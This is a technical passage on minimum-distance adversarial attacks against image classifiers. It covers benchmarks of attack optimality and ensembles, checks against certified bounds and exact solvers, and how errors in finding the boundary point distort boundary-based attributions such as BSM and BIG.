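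Results from Cinà and colleagues support the view that PGD itself was not the main problem. They ran PGD inside their search over ten radii, with about 100 steps at each. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, PGD scored 93.6% on their measure of attack quality, against 95.8% for Carlini–Wagner from the same library. Wang and colleagues used a different network but the same number of steps per radius, so better radii probably close most of the gap.

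### Scoring attacks against the best known distance

Cinà and colleagues call their measure of attack quality optimality. They define it with the areas under two curves of the network's accuracy against the radius, one for the attack itself and one for the smallest distances that any attack found. For images that the network classifies correctly at the start, the definition reduces to a comparison of average distances:

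optimality = (D − average of min(d, D)) / (D − average of d*).

Here d is the distance the attack finds for an image, d* is the smallest distance any attack finds for it, and D is the largest d* in the test set. The score is 100% for an attack that always matches the best known distance and 0% for one that never finds a point closer than D.

For example, suppose the best known distances for three images are 1, 2 and 3, and an attack finds 1, 2.5 and 3. Then D = 3, the attack's average is 2.17 and the best average is 2, so the score is 0.83 / 1 = 83%. If we add a fourth image for which the attack and the best known result are both 9, the score rises to 98%, although the attack's error on the second image is unchanged. One distant image can bring every attack's score close to 100%, and a gap of one or two percentage points can correspond to large errors on a few images.

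Cinà and colleagues scored 102 implementations of 20 attacks, with a limit of 2,000 queries per image. For l2, DDN and AutoPGD tied for first at 92.9% across five CIFAR-10 networks, and DDN also led across four ImageNet networks. For l-infinity, targeted AutoPGD led with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. For l1, a primal-dual attack (PDPGD) led on CIFAR-10 with 93.2%, and AutoPGD led on ImageNet with 98%. No attack averaged 100%, so even the best missed some closer points that others found.

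These averages include networks with unusual defences, so the ranking can be misleading for anyone who wants to explain an ordinary network. ALMA, for example, is not among the top five for l2 on CIFAR-10, mainly because it scored 37.6% on a network whose defence makes gradients unreliable and 62.5% on one trained to resist unfamiliar kinds of attack. On the undefended network it scored 98.9%, level with the best. The table gives l2 scores for the undefended network and the average number of queries per image.

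| Attack | Queries | Optimality |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 28 | 67.2% |
| Single gradient step | 60 | 45.5% |
| TrustRegion | 81 | 87.6% |
| Targeted AutoPGD | 1,028 | 98.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1,560 | 95.8% |
| PDGD | 1,976 | 97.9% |
| FAB | 1,981 | 96.9% |
| PGD | 1,990 | 93.6% |
| ALMA | 1,998 | 98.9% |
| DDN | 2,000 | 98.0% |
| FMN | 2,000 | 97.6% |

The TrustRegion attack adjusts the length of each step according to how well a simple local approximation predicted the effect of the previous step. With 81 queries, it came within about 11 points of attacks that used up to 25 times as many queries. This makes it a useful first pass over a large set of inputs, but only for ordinary networks. On a robustly trained CIFAR-10 network, both versions of TrustRegion found a misclassified point for fewer than 40% of the images.

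A faulty or badly configured implementation can worsen the results more than a small budget does. On the undefended network, the original code for FMN scored 97.6%, while Foolbox's version scored 66.2%, lower than DeepFool's score with 28 queries. One library's AutoPGD stopped after a single forward pass and changed the prediction for only 5% of the images. Running two implementations of the same attack on a few inputs would reveal errors of this size before a long search begins.

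### Combining attacks with larger budgets

No attack is best for every image, so a search with more than 2,000 queries can run several attacks and keep the closest result. Scionis and colleagues studied how to divide budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries among minimum-norm attacks. They first ran a large pool of attacks on 17 networks, with up to 1,000 queries per run, and recorded how the distance fell during each run. The pool included runs aimed at nine rival classes and, for most attacks, five random restarts.

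A greedy algorithm then built the ensembles. At each stage, it added a new run or extended an existing one, choosing the block of queries that would raise average optimality the most per query. The larger ensembles contain the smaller ones, so a user can start with 4,000 queries and continue later without losing work.

The resulting division favours new starting points and targets over longer runs. For l2, the 4,000-query ensemble uses 2,300 queries for basic runs of ALMA, PDGD and APGD-min (with two losses), and 1,700 for restarts. With 12,000 queries, the basic runs get 3,300, and restarts and targeted runs get 8,700. The l1 ensembles include FMN, but its basic run gets 100 queries, a tenth of the maximum. The l2 ensembles leave out DDN, even though it did so well on its own in the earlier benchmark. An ensemble benefits most from attacks that succeed on different images, and these are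 not necessarily the ones with the best individual scores.

Scionis and colleagues tested the ensembles on 13 networks that the algorithm had not used. Their baseline was AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. It runs AutoPGD with cross-entropy, then AutoPGD with the DLR loss, FAB and Square Attack. The average optimality scores were:

| Norm | AutoAttack | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
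|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| l2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| l-infinity | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.6% |

Doubling the budget from 4,000 to 8,000 queries raised the l2 score by 0.5 points, and the next 4,000 queries added only 0.2. For l-infinity, tripling the budget gained less than 0.3 points. The largest l2 ensemble nearly matches the full pool with a fraction of the queries. The full pool would take roughly 95,000 queries per image, with seven basic runs, nine targets for each and five restarts for five of them.

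The averages hide some variation between networks. On one ImageNet network, the l2 score rose from 96.7% to 98.4% with a larger budget, and 4,000 queries left more room for improvement than on any other network in the test. For some other networks, the 4,000-query ensemble already scored above 99%. The right budget depends on the network, and a good average score on other networks does not guarantee that a search is nearly finished.

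### AutoAttack as a cost baseline

AutoAttack tests a single radius and stops on an image as soon as one of its attacks succeeds, so the number of queries it uses depends heavily on the network. Scionis and colleagues measured averages of 372 to 7,006 queries per image for l2 on the 13 test networks. These figures are consistent with about 200 queries for an image if the first attack soon succeeds and about 9,700 if all four fail.

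AutoAttack uses the most queries when the radius is too small to reach the boundary, and a search for the closest point has to test such radii repeatedly. If a bisection used AutoAttack at ten radii and half of them were too small, it would take nearly 50,000 queries for one image. AutoAttack also returns only success or failure at the given radius, so Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten radii per network and interpolate between the results to estimate its optimality. Its scores in the table are therefore approximate.

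The comparison is closer at a single radius. Scionis and colleagues used the standard test radius for each norm and dataset and compared how many images the networks still classified correctly under each attack. With 12,000 queries, their ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack in 28 of 39 combinations of test network and norm. These included all 13 networks for l2, but AutoAttack kept a slight advantage for l-infinity. The largest difference for l2 was on an ImageNet network that classified 20.3% of the images correctly under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble, which means AutoAttack had missed a misclassified point within the radius for about one image in twenty.

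### What the scores leave out

All 30 networks in the ensemble study were robustly trained or had other defences. Many explanations concern undefended networks, where the boundary is usually much closer and the best division of queries may be different. The results for the undefended CIFAR-10 network suggest that a single good attack with 1,000 to 2,000 queries does well on such networks. But the percentages in the two studies are not directly comparable, because the pools of attacks differ.

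An optimality score also depends on the other attacks in the pool. If they all miss the closest boundary point, an attack that misses it too can score 100%. In the running example, if every run started at (0, 0), all of the gradient-based attacks would end at or near (3, 0). The best known l2 distance would then be about 3, although the true distance is 1.70. Random restarts reduce this risk, but both studies used only gradient-based attacks, which could all miss the same points. Scionis and colleagues suggest adding gradient-free attacks.

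### When a single step is enough

The search that needs the least computation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step. It computes the gradient g of the loss at the input x and moves every feature by the same amount r, to x + r·sign(g). This takes three queries: one forward pass for the loss, one backward pass for the gradient and one forward pass to check the new prediction. Each additional radius needs only one more forward pass, since the direction stays the same.

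Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, argue for using FGSM when a task requires distances for a very large number of points. They estimate how much decision boundary a region contains by sampling random points in it and measuring the share that lie within a small distance of the boundary. The sampling error of this estimate depends on the number of points rather than the number of features. FGSM can test 666 points with the 2,000 queries that one search would use.

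They accept a weaker attack because they only test short distances, over which the gradient at the starting point is still a good guide. They also expect FGSM to suit ReLU networks, which are linear within each region. With thousands of features, the ratio between the l-infinity and l2 distances is nearly the same for most flat boundaries, so using l-infinity instead of l2 would only rescale their estimates and does little harm in their application. For a counterfactual, however, the two norms can lead to quite different points.

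Burfitt and colleagues also found that the method can fail on networks trained well beyond the point of best test performance. In these networks, gradients far from the boundary often became so small that the computer rounded them to zero, which leaves FGSM with no direction to follow. They recommend a different attack for regions far from the training data.

The running example shows when one step is enough. From (0, 1.2), the gradient of −f is (1, 4), so FGSM increases both features equally and reaches the boundary at (0.44, 1.64). This is the closest boundary point under l-infinity, because it lies in the same linear region as the input. From (0, 0), the gradient is (1, 0), so the step reaches the boundary at (3, 0), more than twice as far away under that norm as the closest point, (1.4, 1.4). A PGD run from the same input would use many more queries and reach the same point.

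## Checking how far the result is from the true closest point

An attack returns a boundary point without showing whether a closer one exists. Five checks can help determine this, ranging from a single forward pass to an exact solver. In the running example, f(x1, x2) = 3 − x1 − 4·max(0, x2 − 1), gradient-based attacks starting from the input (0, 0) reach (3, 0), but the closest boundary point is (0.41, 1.65), at distance 1.70. The table gives the result of each check for (3, 0).

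| Check | Typical cost | Result for (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Are the two highest logits equal? | One forward pass | Yes |
| Is the displacement parallel to the gradient of their difference? | One forward and one backward pass | Yes |
| Do other searches find the same point? | Several more searches | Yes, unless one starts where x2 is above 1 |
| How large is the gap to a certified lower bound? | From a few passes to hours | The true distance is between 1.49 and 3 |
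| What does an exact solver find? | Exponential in the worst case | A closer point, (0.41, 1.65) |

### Equal logits

Because of rounding, the two highest logits will rarely match exactly, even at a good boundary point. The remaining gap doesn't by itself show how far the point is from the boundary, because multiplying all logits by 100 multiplies the gap by 100 without moving the boundary. Dividing the gap by the length of its gradient gives a rough distance. For example, at (3.06, 0), f is −0.06 and its gradient has length 1, so the point is about 0.06 past the boundary.

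This check detects failed searches that return a point in the original class, and successful ones that stop far beyond the boundary. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2019) gives an example of the second case. An attack on an image of a ship, which minimised the loss for the class "plane" within an l2 radius of 0.5, returned a point at distance 0.494. The paper's own method found a boundary point at 0.178. The directions from the image to the two points differed by only 12.7°. If the boundary were flat, a line at that angle would cross it at 0.182, so the attack had probably found a good direction and then gone much too far. Bisection would have removed most of the error.

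### The first-order condition

Let g be the logit of the original class minus that of the rival, p the candidate point and d = p − x its displacement from the input. Split d into a part along the gradient ∇g(p) and a part s perpendicular to it. The part s runs along the boundary, so a small move from p by −εs changes g only by an amount of order ε², and a correction of the same order returns to the boundary. The squared distance to the input changes by

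−2ε‖s‖² + (terms of order ε²).

If s is not zero, this is negative for small enough ε, and there is a closer boundary point nearby. At the closest point s must therefore be zero, which gives

d = −μ∇g(p), with μ ≥ 0.

The sign follows because g is positive all the way from the input to the closest point, so it can't be rising on arrival.

The check computes cos θ = −d·∇g(p) / (‖d‖ ‖∇g(p)‖), which should be 1. If it is smaller, ‖d‖·cos θ estimates the distance from the input to the boundary, assuming the boundary through p is flat. In an earlier example, DeepFool stopped at (2.04, 1.24), which is on the boundary at distance 2.38 from the input. The cosine there is 0.71, an angle of 45°, so the estimate is 2.38 × 0.71, or about 1.70, which matches the true distance.

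For another lp norm, the ratio becomes −d·∇g(p) / (‖d‖_p ‖∇g(p)‖_q), where the subscripts satisfy 1/p + 1/q = 1, and it should again be 1. At (1.4, 1.4), the closest point under l-infinity, the ratio is 7 / (1.4 × 5) = 1.

When features have limits, the condition d_i = −μ·∂g/∂x_i applies only to features strictly inside their range. A feature at its upper limit must instead satisfy d_i ≤ −μ·∂g/∂x_i, because the limit may have stopped it from rising further. At a lower limit, the inequality is reversed. Suppose x2 can't exceed 1.5 in the example. The closest valid point is then (1, 1.5), where the gradient is (−1, −4). Feature x1 is inside its range and gives μ = 1, and x2 passes because d_2 = 1.5 is less than −μ·∂g/∂x_2 = 4. Without this adjustment, the check would give an angle of 20° and wrongly reject the point.

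The check can also reject a correct answer at a kink, where the boundary has no single normal. For the input (4, 2), which belongs to class B, the closest boundary point is the corner (3, 1). The displacement (−1, −1) is not parallel to either normal there, (1, 0) or (1, 4). At a kink, the reversed displacement only has to be a combination of the neighbouring normals with non-negative weights, here 0.75·(1, 0) + 0.25·(1, 4) = (1, 1).

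In a ReLU network, if p lies inside a linear region and passes the l2 check, no point on the hyperplane containing its piece of the boundary is closer to the input, so any closer boundary point must lie on another piece. The check is weaker on a curved boundary, where p can pass even though neighbouring boundary points are closer. This happens when the boundary bends tightly enough around the input.

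The point (3, 0) passes both checks because it is the closest point on the vertical piece, and neither check takes the slanted piece into account.

### Agreement between searches

Only a search that reaches other pieces of the boundary can reveal this error. If two searches return different distances, the farther point is not the closest. Agreement between searches is weaker evidence that they found the closest point, especially if they started from the same place.

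Yousefzadeh and O'Leary searched for the closest boundary point with their own algorithm and others from three optimisation packages. The algorithms almost always converged to the same point, and the interior-point methods found a closer one for fewer than 5% of the images. This gave them confidence that they had usually found the closest point. But they recommend starting the search from the input, and in the running example every gradient-based method that starts there converges to (3, 0).

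Random restarts give a more definite bound. If n independent restarts find no closer point, then with 95% confidence the chance that a single restart would find one is below about 3/n, or 3% for 100 restarts. A closer point may still exist, because the bound only limits how often restarts would find it. When the example has eight irrelevant features, FAB's restarts succeed only 1.3% of the time, so 100 of them could easily all return (3, 0).

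*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) gives evidence that errors on real images are shared in this way. It compared the Carlini–Wagner attack with proven minima for nine target classes per image. When the attack did badly for one target, it often did badly for the others too. For one image of the digit 9, the proven minima were 21% to 47% better than the attack's results. For most targets, the gradient had initially led away from the closest point. A small step towards the proven minimum was enough to correct the attack's direction, but random steps did not help much.

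For an explanation, the points and their normals should agree as well as the distances.

### Signs that an attack has failed

Agreement also means little if every attack has the same technical problem. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, propose six automatic warnings:

| Indicator | What triggers it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or can't be computed | Approximate the derivative of the faulty component |
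| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points within 0.001 of the input | Average the loss over random perturbations |
| Silent success | The last point is not misclassified, but an earlier one was | Keep the best point of the run |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or larger ones |
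| Transfer failure | The result fools a substitute network but not the real one | Include the missing parts of the real network in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a limit on the radius | Change the loss |

They tested the indicators on defences whose original evaluations were already known to be wrong. For one ensemble of networks, the original attack used ten PGD steps, and the incomplete-optimisation warning appeared for every image. With 100 steps, the share of images that the ensemble still classified correctly fell from 48% to 0%. For a defence that produces noisy gradients, the remedies reduced this share from 67% to 9%, but some warnings remained, so stronger attacks may exist. No warning appeared for two evaluations that they considered sound.

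The last indicator is particularly relevant to a boundary search. With no limit on the radius, the search area includes inputs from every class, so a failure must come from the attack itself. Pintor and colleagues tested AutoPGD on six published robust networks and found that it failed this test on two to ten of the ten images tested per network. A boundary search that uses only AutoPGD could therefore miss nearby points on networks like these.

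They warn that a stronger attack may exist even when no indicator is triggered. In the running example, PGD from (0, 0) with radius 2 and 100 steps ends at (2, 0) and misses the boundary. No indicator is triggered because the gradient is usable, the loss is stable and has levelled off, no earlier step succeeded, the attack used no substitute network, and an attack without a radius limit reaches class B.

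### The gap to a certified lower bound

A certified lower bound applies to every direction, including those no attack has searched. If an attack finds a boundary point at distance U and a certificate rules out all boundary points within distance L, the true distance is between L and U, so U is at most U/L times the true distance.

The simplest certificate uses a Lipschitz constant K, an upper limit on how much a function can change per unit of distance. If the margin over a rival class is g(x), it can't reach zero within a distance of g(x)/K from x. With several rival classes, the certificate is the smallest of these distances. In the example, the steepest slope of f is √17, so there is no boundary point within 3/√17 ≈ 0.73. The attack's distance of 3 could therefore be up to 4.12 times the true minimum distance.

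A local calculation does better. Within distance 1 of the input, x2 can't exceed 1, so the slope is only 1 and f is still at least 2 at radius 1. Beyond that, f can fall by at most √17 per unit of distance. It therefore stays positive up to

1 + 2/√17 ≈ 1.49.

The true distance is 1.70, so this certificate is quite tight. It limits the possible error of (0.41, 1.65) to 14%, but it allows (3, 0) to be about twice as far away as the closest point. A large gap alone doesn't show whether the attack found a point that is too far away or the certificate is loose. For example, the global constant gives a ratio of 2.33 even for the correct point.

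For a deep network, multiplying the largest possible slopes of the layers gives a valid Lipschitz constant, but any overestimates multiply too. If each of ten layers contributes a factor twice as large as necessary, the certified distance is about a thousand times too small. Bound propagation and exact verifiers give tighter certificates but take more computation.

A verifier can also test a single radius, such as 0.9·U, instead of searching for the largest one it can certify. If it proves that no boundary point lies within 0.9·U, the attack's distance is at most 11% larger than the true distance. If it returns a misclassified point, the attack missed a closer boundary point, and the search can restart from the returned point. For (3, 0), the radius is 2.7, and a verifier would return a point of class B at once. If the verifier runs out of time, the test gives no information.

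The explanation can be wrong even when the gap is small. In the earlier variant of the example, where a third class overtakes A to the right of x1 = 1.6, the closest boundary point is (1.6, 0), with normal (1, 0). A certified lower bound of 1.55 on the distance would show that the point (0.41, 1.65) is at most 10% farther away than the closest boundary point, but the normal there is (1, 4), which ranks x2 above x1.

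Some methods, such as CLEVER, estimate the largest slope by sampling gradients at random points. This takes less computation than a proof, but the result isn't a certificate because the samples may miss the steepest part. In the example, there is a 0.11 probability that ten random points within radius 2 all have x2 below 1. The estimated slope is then 1, and the method would report no boundary points in the ball, although one lies at distance 1.70.

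### Estimates from the gradient at the input

The length of DeepFool's first step, |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖, is a linear estimate of the distance that takes even less computation. In the example, it is 3, which is too large. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found that linear estimates can also be far too small. They trained a 12-layer network with smooth activations to distinguish ships from planes in CIFAR-10, using 200 numbers derived from each image instead of its pixels. They compared linear estimates with the boundary points they computed, which they call flip points, a term from their earlier paper *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* (2019).

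For distances below 0.01, the linear estimate was too small by a factor of about two. For larger distances, the factor sometimes reached 20 or more. Following the gradient's direction until it crossed the boundary removed most of this error. The crossing was on average only 1.06 times as far away as the computed closest point. For 7% of the images, though, the line left the range of valid images before it reached the boundary.

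The direction was less reliable than the distance, and its angle to the computed closest point tended to grow with the distance to the boundary. Their plots along lines between boundary points also show that the boundary is strongly curved, so they warn against fitting a flat surface to it. These results come from one network with 84% accuracy, and the reference points are the best their solvers found, not proven minima. Still, the results are a good reason to check a linear assumption before relying on it.

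Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, prove how large the error of such a line search can be. Let t be the distance at which the line from x along the gradient first crosses the boundary, and let D be the true l2 distance. They show that for every angle α below 45° there is a radius σ such that, whenever D is less than σ,

D ≤ t ≤ 2·cos(α)·D.

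The factor ρ = 2·cos α lies between √2 and 2. The proof uses the fact that, for inputs near a smooth boundary, the gradient at the input is within an angle α of the gradient at the closest point, and the boundary near that point fits between two parallel planes. If the planes are close enough together, a line in nearly the right direction must cross the boundary within ρ times the true distance. A larger α allows a larger error in direction but requires a flatter boundary. The safe radius given by the formula is largest at ρ ≈ 1.461, where the true distance is at least t/1.461, or 68% of t.

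Because D is never more than t, a user who knows σ only has to check that t is below it. But the theorem has three assumptions:

- The function f has derivatives of every order.
- It is positive everywhere outside some large ball, so the boundary is bounded.
- Its gradient is never zero on the boundary.

Brau and colleagues argue that the second assumption is harmless, since f can be altered far from the data without affecting any relevant input. The first assumption is a more serious problem for ReLU networks. They suggest treating the network as an approximation of a smooth function, but smoothing a kink creates strong curvature, which makes σ small.

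The example shows that near a kink, the gradient can lead away from the closest piece of the boundary. From (2.9, 0.99), it leads to the vertical piece, 0.1 away, while the slanted piece is only 0.034 away. The ratio of these distances is 2.9, above the theorem's maximum of 2, even though the input is very close to the boundary. Similar inputs exist at any distance from the corner, so no radius σ works for the unsmoothed function.

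For an ordinary network, σ is also impossible to compute in practice, because it depends on the smallest gradient and the strongest curvature near the boundary. Brau and colleagues therefore estimated it as the smallest distance at which any image in a random 60% of the test set violated the bound for ρ = 1.461. Their reference distance was the shortest found by three attacks, so it could be larger than the true distance. The averages in the table cover images whose reference distance was at most 2.0 for the digits and traffic signs, and at most 0.5 for the other two datasets.

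| Network | Average line-search distance | Average reference distance | Estimated σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST digits | 1.467 | 1.172 | 0.59 |
| LeNet, Fashion-MNIST clothing | 0.385 | 0.255 | 0.08 |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-10 | 0.483 | 0.283 | 0.13 |
| MicronNet, German traffic signs | 1.667 | 1.204 | 0.58 |

In every row, the estimated radius is at most about half the average reference distance, so the bound covers only the inputs nearest the boundary. Brau and colleagues then ran four attacks with the radius limited to t/1.461. No attack succeeded on an image within the estimated σ for the digits and traffic signs, but a few did for the other two networks, which proves that those two estimates were too large.

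They also compared their lower bound with CLEVER's, allowing each method about 20 evaluations per class. For images within the estimated σ, their bound exceeded the reference distance in at most 0.54% of cases, while CLEVER's did so in 32% to 67%. The comparison favours their method because they had set σ so that the bound held for most of these images, and because CLEVER's recommended setting uses 512,000 gradient evaluations, far more than it was allowed here.

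Another provable estimate uses a grid instead of smoothness. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) searches only grid points and proves that the resulting distance exceeds the true one by at most an amount set by the grid spacing. The proof requires the margin at every grid point to be large compared with the spacing and the network's Lipschitz constants. A finer grid reduces the error, but ten values for each of 784 pixels already give 10^784 points.

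### Comparisons with exact minima

An exact solver can measure the error directly, but only on networks small enough for it to finish. One option is to train a small network on the same data, run the same attacks on it and compare the results with the solver's. This tests the search procedure, although the error on the full network may be larger.

Carlini and colleagues made the first such comparison in 2017. Their MNIST network had about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden units, and classified 97% of images correctly. They ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on ten images with nine target classes each, then used the Reluplex solver with bisection to find the minimum distance to within 0.001. Under the l-infinity norm, the solver finished 38 of the 90 cases. The proven minima improved on the attack's distances by 11.6% on average, and by 30% or 40% in individual cases.

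For a second version of the network, trained on adversarial examples, the solver finished 81 cases under l-infinity and 64 under l1, with average improvements of 11.6% and 6.3%. The first network's results under l1 show little because they come from only six finished cases. The finished cases are also not typical, because the solver mostly finished where the boundary was close. For the first network under l-infinity, the attack's average distance was 0.042 in the finished cases and 0.063 over all 90.

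*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compared PGD with an exact solver at fixed l-infinity radii. The solver found a misclassified point for every image on which PGD succeeded, and for some on which PGD failed. For two of the networks, it determined whether such a point existed within the radius for every test image. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) used the same approach on a small MNIST network at radius 0.4 and found no gap between the solver's upper and lower bounds.

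Marro and Lombardi (2023) ran a much larger comparison in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, using 18 networks with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters and more than 2,200 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image, they ran six attacks and a search with random noise, then computed the exact minimum l-infinity distance with a mixed-integer solver. The whole process took about 45,000 core-hours. The table shows how far the average attack distance exceeded the exact minimum, averaged over the nine networks for each dataset.

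| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Single gradient step | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Brendel–Bethge | 18.5% | 508.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| PGD without a random start | 10.9% | 20.0% |
| Closest result of all searches | 4.1% | 2.2% |

No attack was best on both datasets, and combining them all worked far better than any single attack. The single step and the random noise added almost nothing to the combination. More computation did not always help. The Brendel–Bethge figure for CIFAR-10 comes from a setting with 5,000 very small steps. With 200 larger steps, the attack's error fell to 50.6%, and the combined error of all attacks fell slightly, to 2.0%.

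The gap was also larger after adversarial training than after standard training. Of the two convolutional designs tested on MNIST, the one with fewer filters had a gap of 3.4% after standard training and 4.3% after adversarial training. For the one with more filters, the gap rose from 4.5% to 8.8%.

Marro and Lombardi found that the attack distances were strongly correlated with the exact ones (average R² above 0.99). They suggest correcting the attack's distance with a fitted line, since a robustness check needs only the distance. This correction doesn't help with explanations, which need the point itself, because it can't move a point from the wrong piece of the boundary to the right one.

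The true errors may be larger than these averages because Marro and Lombardi excluded the cases that the solver could not settle (about 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10), which may also be the hardest for attacks. Their CIFAR-10 networks were shallow and classified at most 56% of images correctly. None of these exact comparisons used the l2 norm, so they give only indirect evidence about the l2 searches behind many explanations.

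## How search error changes gradient-based attributions

A boundary point slightly too far from the input usually changes an attribution very little, but a point on the wrong piece of the boundary can reverse the ranking of the features. If the search never reaches the boundary, the attribution does not describe it. Experiments on image classifiers show how well such attributions pick out the object in a picture, but they provide little evidence of how much search error degrades the attributions.

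### Two boundary-based attributions

The simplest gradient-based attribution is the saliency map, which is the gradient of the predicted class's logit f_c at the input x. Wang and colleagues define the Boundary-based Saliency Map (BSM) as the same gradient at the closest boundary point x′:

BSM(x) = ∇f_c(x′).

This describes only one piece of the boundary, so they also adapt Integrated Gradients (IG), which averages gradients along a line. IG needs a reference input b, called the baseline, which is often a black image. The score of feature i is

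(x_i − b_i) × (average of ∂f_c/∂x_i on the straight line from b to x).

Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG) uses x′ as the baseline, so it integrates gradients along the straight line from x′ to x. In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant within each linear region, so each region's gradient is weighted by the length of the line inside that region. The line from x′ stays close to x, unlike a line from a black image, which crosses many regions far from x.

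The factor x_i − b_i makes the result sensitive to the baseline. A pixel with the same value as the baseline scores zero whatever its gradient, so a black dog gets little credit when the baseline is black. Wang and colleagues tested this on a photograph of a black dog and a white dog that the network labelled "Labrador retriever". With a black baseline, IG credited the white dog and gave the black one mixed scores, whereas BIG mostly credited the black dog. Only removing the black dog changed the prediction, so BIG's attribution was correct for this one picture.

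The same factor exposes BIG to search error, because any feature that the search leaves unchanged scores zero.

IG and BIG scores add up to the difference between the function's values at x and at the baseline, a property known as completeness. In the running example, f(x1, x2) = 3 − x1 − 4·max(0, x2 − 1) is the margin of class A over class B. It is 3 at the input (0, 0) and 0 on the boundary, so the BIG scores for f should always total 3. On the line from the closest boundary point, (0.41, 1.65), to the input, the x1 gradient is −1 throughout, so x1 scores 0.41. The x2 gradient is −4 on the 39% of the line above x2 = 1 and zero on the rest, so x2 scores 2.59.

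The choice of norm affects BIG more than BSM. The boundary has the same normal, (1, 4), at the closest points under l1, l2 and l-infinity, but BIG gives (0, 3), (0.41, 2.59) and (1.4, 1.6) respectively.

### One logit or a difference of two

The boundary between class c and a rival l is where f_c = f_l, so its normal is ∇f_c − ∇f_l. Walker and colleagues use the length of this difference to analyze how robust a locally linear classifier can be. BSM and BIG are defined using gradients of f_c alone, which generally do not point along the normal.

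Suppose the two logits in the example are f_A = 3 − x1 and f_B = 4·max(0, x2 − 1). Their difference is f, so the boundary is the same as before. But the gradient of f_A is (−1, 0) everywhere, so BSM gives x2 no importance and BIG gives (0.41, 0) even when the search finds the exact closest point.

Adding the same function of the input to every logit also changes BSM, although it leaves the probabilities and the boundary unchanged. Replacing f_c with f_c − f_l, where l is the rival class at x′, fixes this. It takes no extra passes, since one backward pass can compute the gradient of the difference. The examples below use the difference.

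### A point on the wrong piece

An attack that starts at (0, 0) and follows the gradient reaches the boundary at (3, 0). The table compares the two attributions at (3, 0) with those at the closest boundary point.

| Boundary point | Distance | BSM | BIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest, (0.41, 1.65) | 1.70 | (−1, −4) | (0.41, 2.59) |
| Found, (3, 0) | 3 | (−1, 0) | (3, 0) |

The two gradients are 76° apart (the cosine is 1/√17). Under BIG, x2's share of the total attribution falls from 86% to zero. Both BIG attributions add up to 3, so a completeness check would not reveal the error.

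The result at (3, 0) is also identical to the ordinary saliency map at the input. If an attack stays in the input's linear region, the gradient at the point it finds is the same as at the input, so its queries add no information to the attribution.

The normal can point in a very different direction even when the error in distance is small. In the earlier variant with a third class, the point (0.41, 1.65) is only 6% farther away than the closest point, but the normals at the two points are 76° apart.

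BIG may reduce this kind of error in a deep network because the lines from two different boundary points end at the same input, so they share the linear regions immediately around it. But the factor x_i − x′_i still differs between them, and in the example that difference is enough to remove x2 from the attribution.

### A point past the boundary

If the attack stops at (3.5, 0), where f = −0.5, BIG gives scores of (3.5, 0). The total is 3.5 instead of 3, and the excess equals how far f is below zero. If the attack goes in the right direction but stops at radius 2, at (0.49, 1.94), BIG gives scores of (0.49, 3.76). The stopping point is 18% too far away and the total is 42% too high, but the share of x2 only rises from 86% to 89%. Overshoot therefore matters mainly to someone who uses the size of the scores.

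Overshooting the boundary does not change BSM if the overshoot stays within one linear region. If it crosses into another region, the error can be as large as when the search finds a point on the wrong piece of the boundary. For example, the input (0, 3) belongs to class B, and its closest boundary point is (−0.29, 1.82), on the slanted piece. An attack that moves in exactly the right direction but stops at (−0.6, 0.6) has crossed the line x2 = 1, and the gradient at that stopping point has no x2 component. Bisecting back to the boundary would restore the correct normal and would take about 20 forward passes.

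### No boundary point at all

When the search by Wang and colleagues failed, BSM and BIG used the last point of a PGD run as if it were on the boundary. The search succeeded for 72.1% of images on the standard ImageNet network and for 74.1% on the one trained against l2 attacks. If these rates hold for the 1,500 images in their main experiment, about 420 attributions for the standard network and 390 for the robust one were not based on a boundary point.

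In the example, PGD with radius 2 gets stuck at the point (2, 0), and BIG gives the attributions (2, 0). These sum to 2, which is 1 less than the margin at the input, because the attack left a margin of 1. Comparing the sum with the margin at the input is therefore a useful check that needs no further queries. A lower sum means that the search stopped before the boundary, and a higher sum means that it went past it. The check only works with the difference of logits, because a single logit has no particular value on the boundary.

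### How far the gradient can drift

A search would be unnecessary if the gradient at the input were already close to the normal. Proposition 1 in the preprint by Wang and colleagues gives a condition for this. They call a saliency map (λ, δ)-locally robust at x if, for every point z within distance δ,

‖∇f(z) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ λ‖z − x‖.

If the closest boundary point x′ is within δ of x, at distance D, and has normal n, then ‖n − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ λD. This follows from substituting z = x′ into the definition, so the proposition adds nothing to its assumption. Its usefulness depends entirely on λ.

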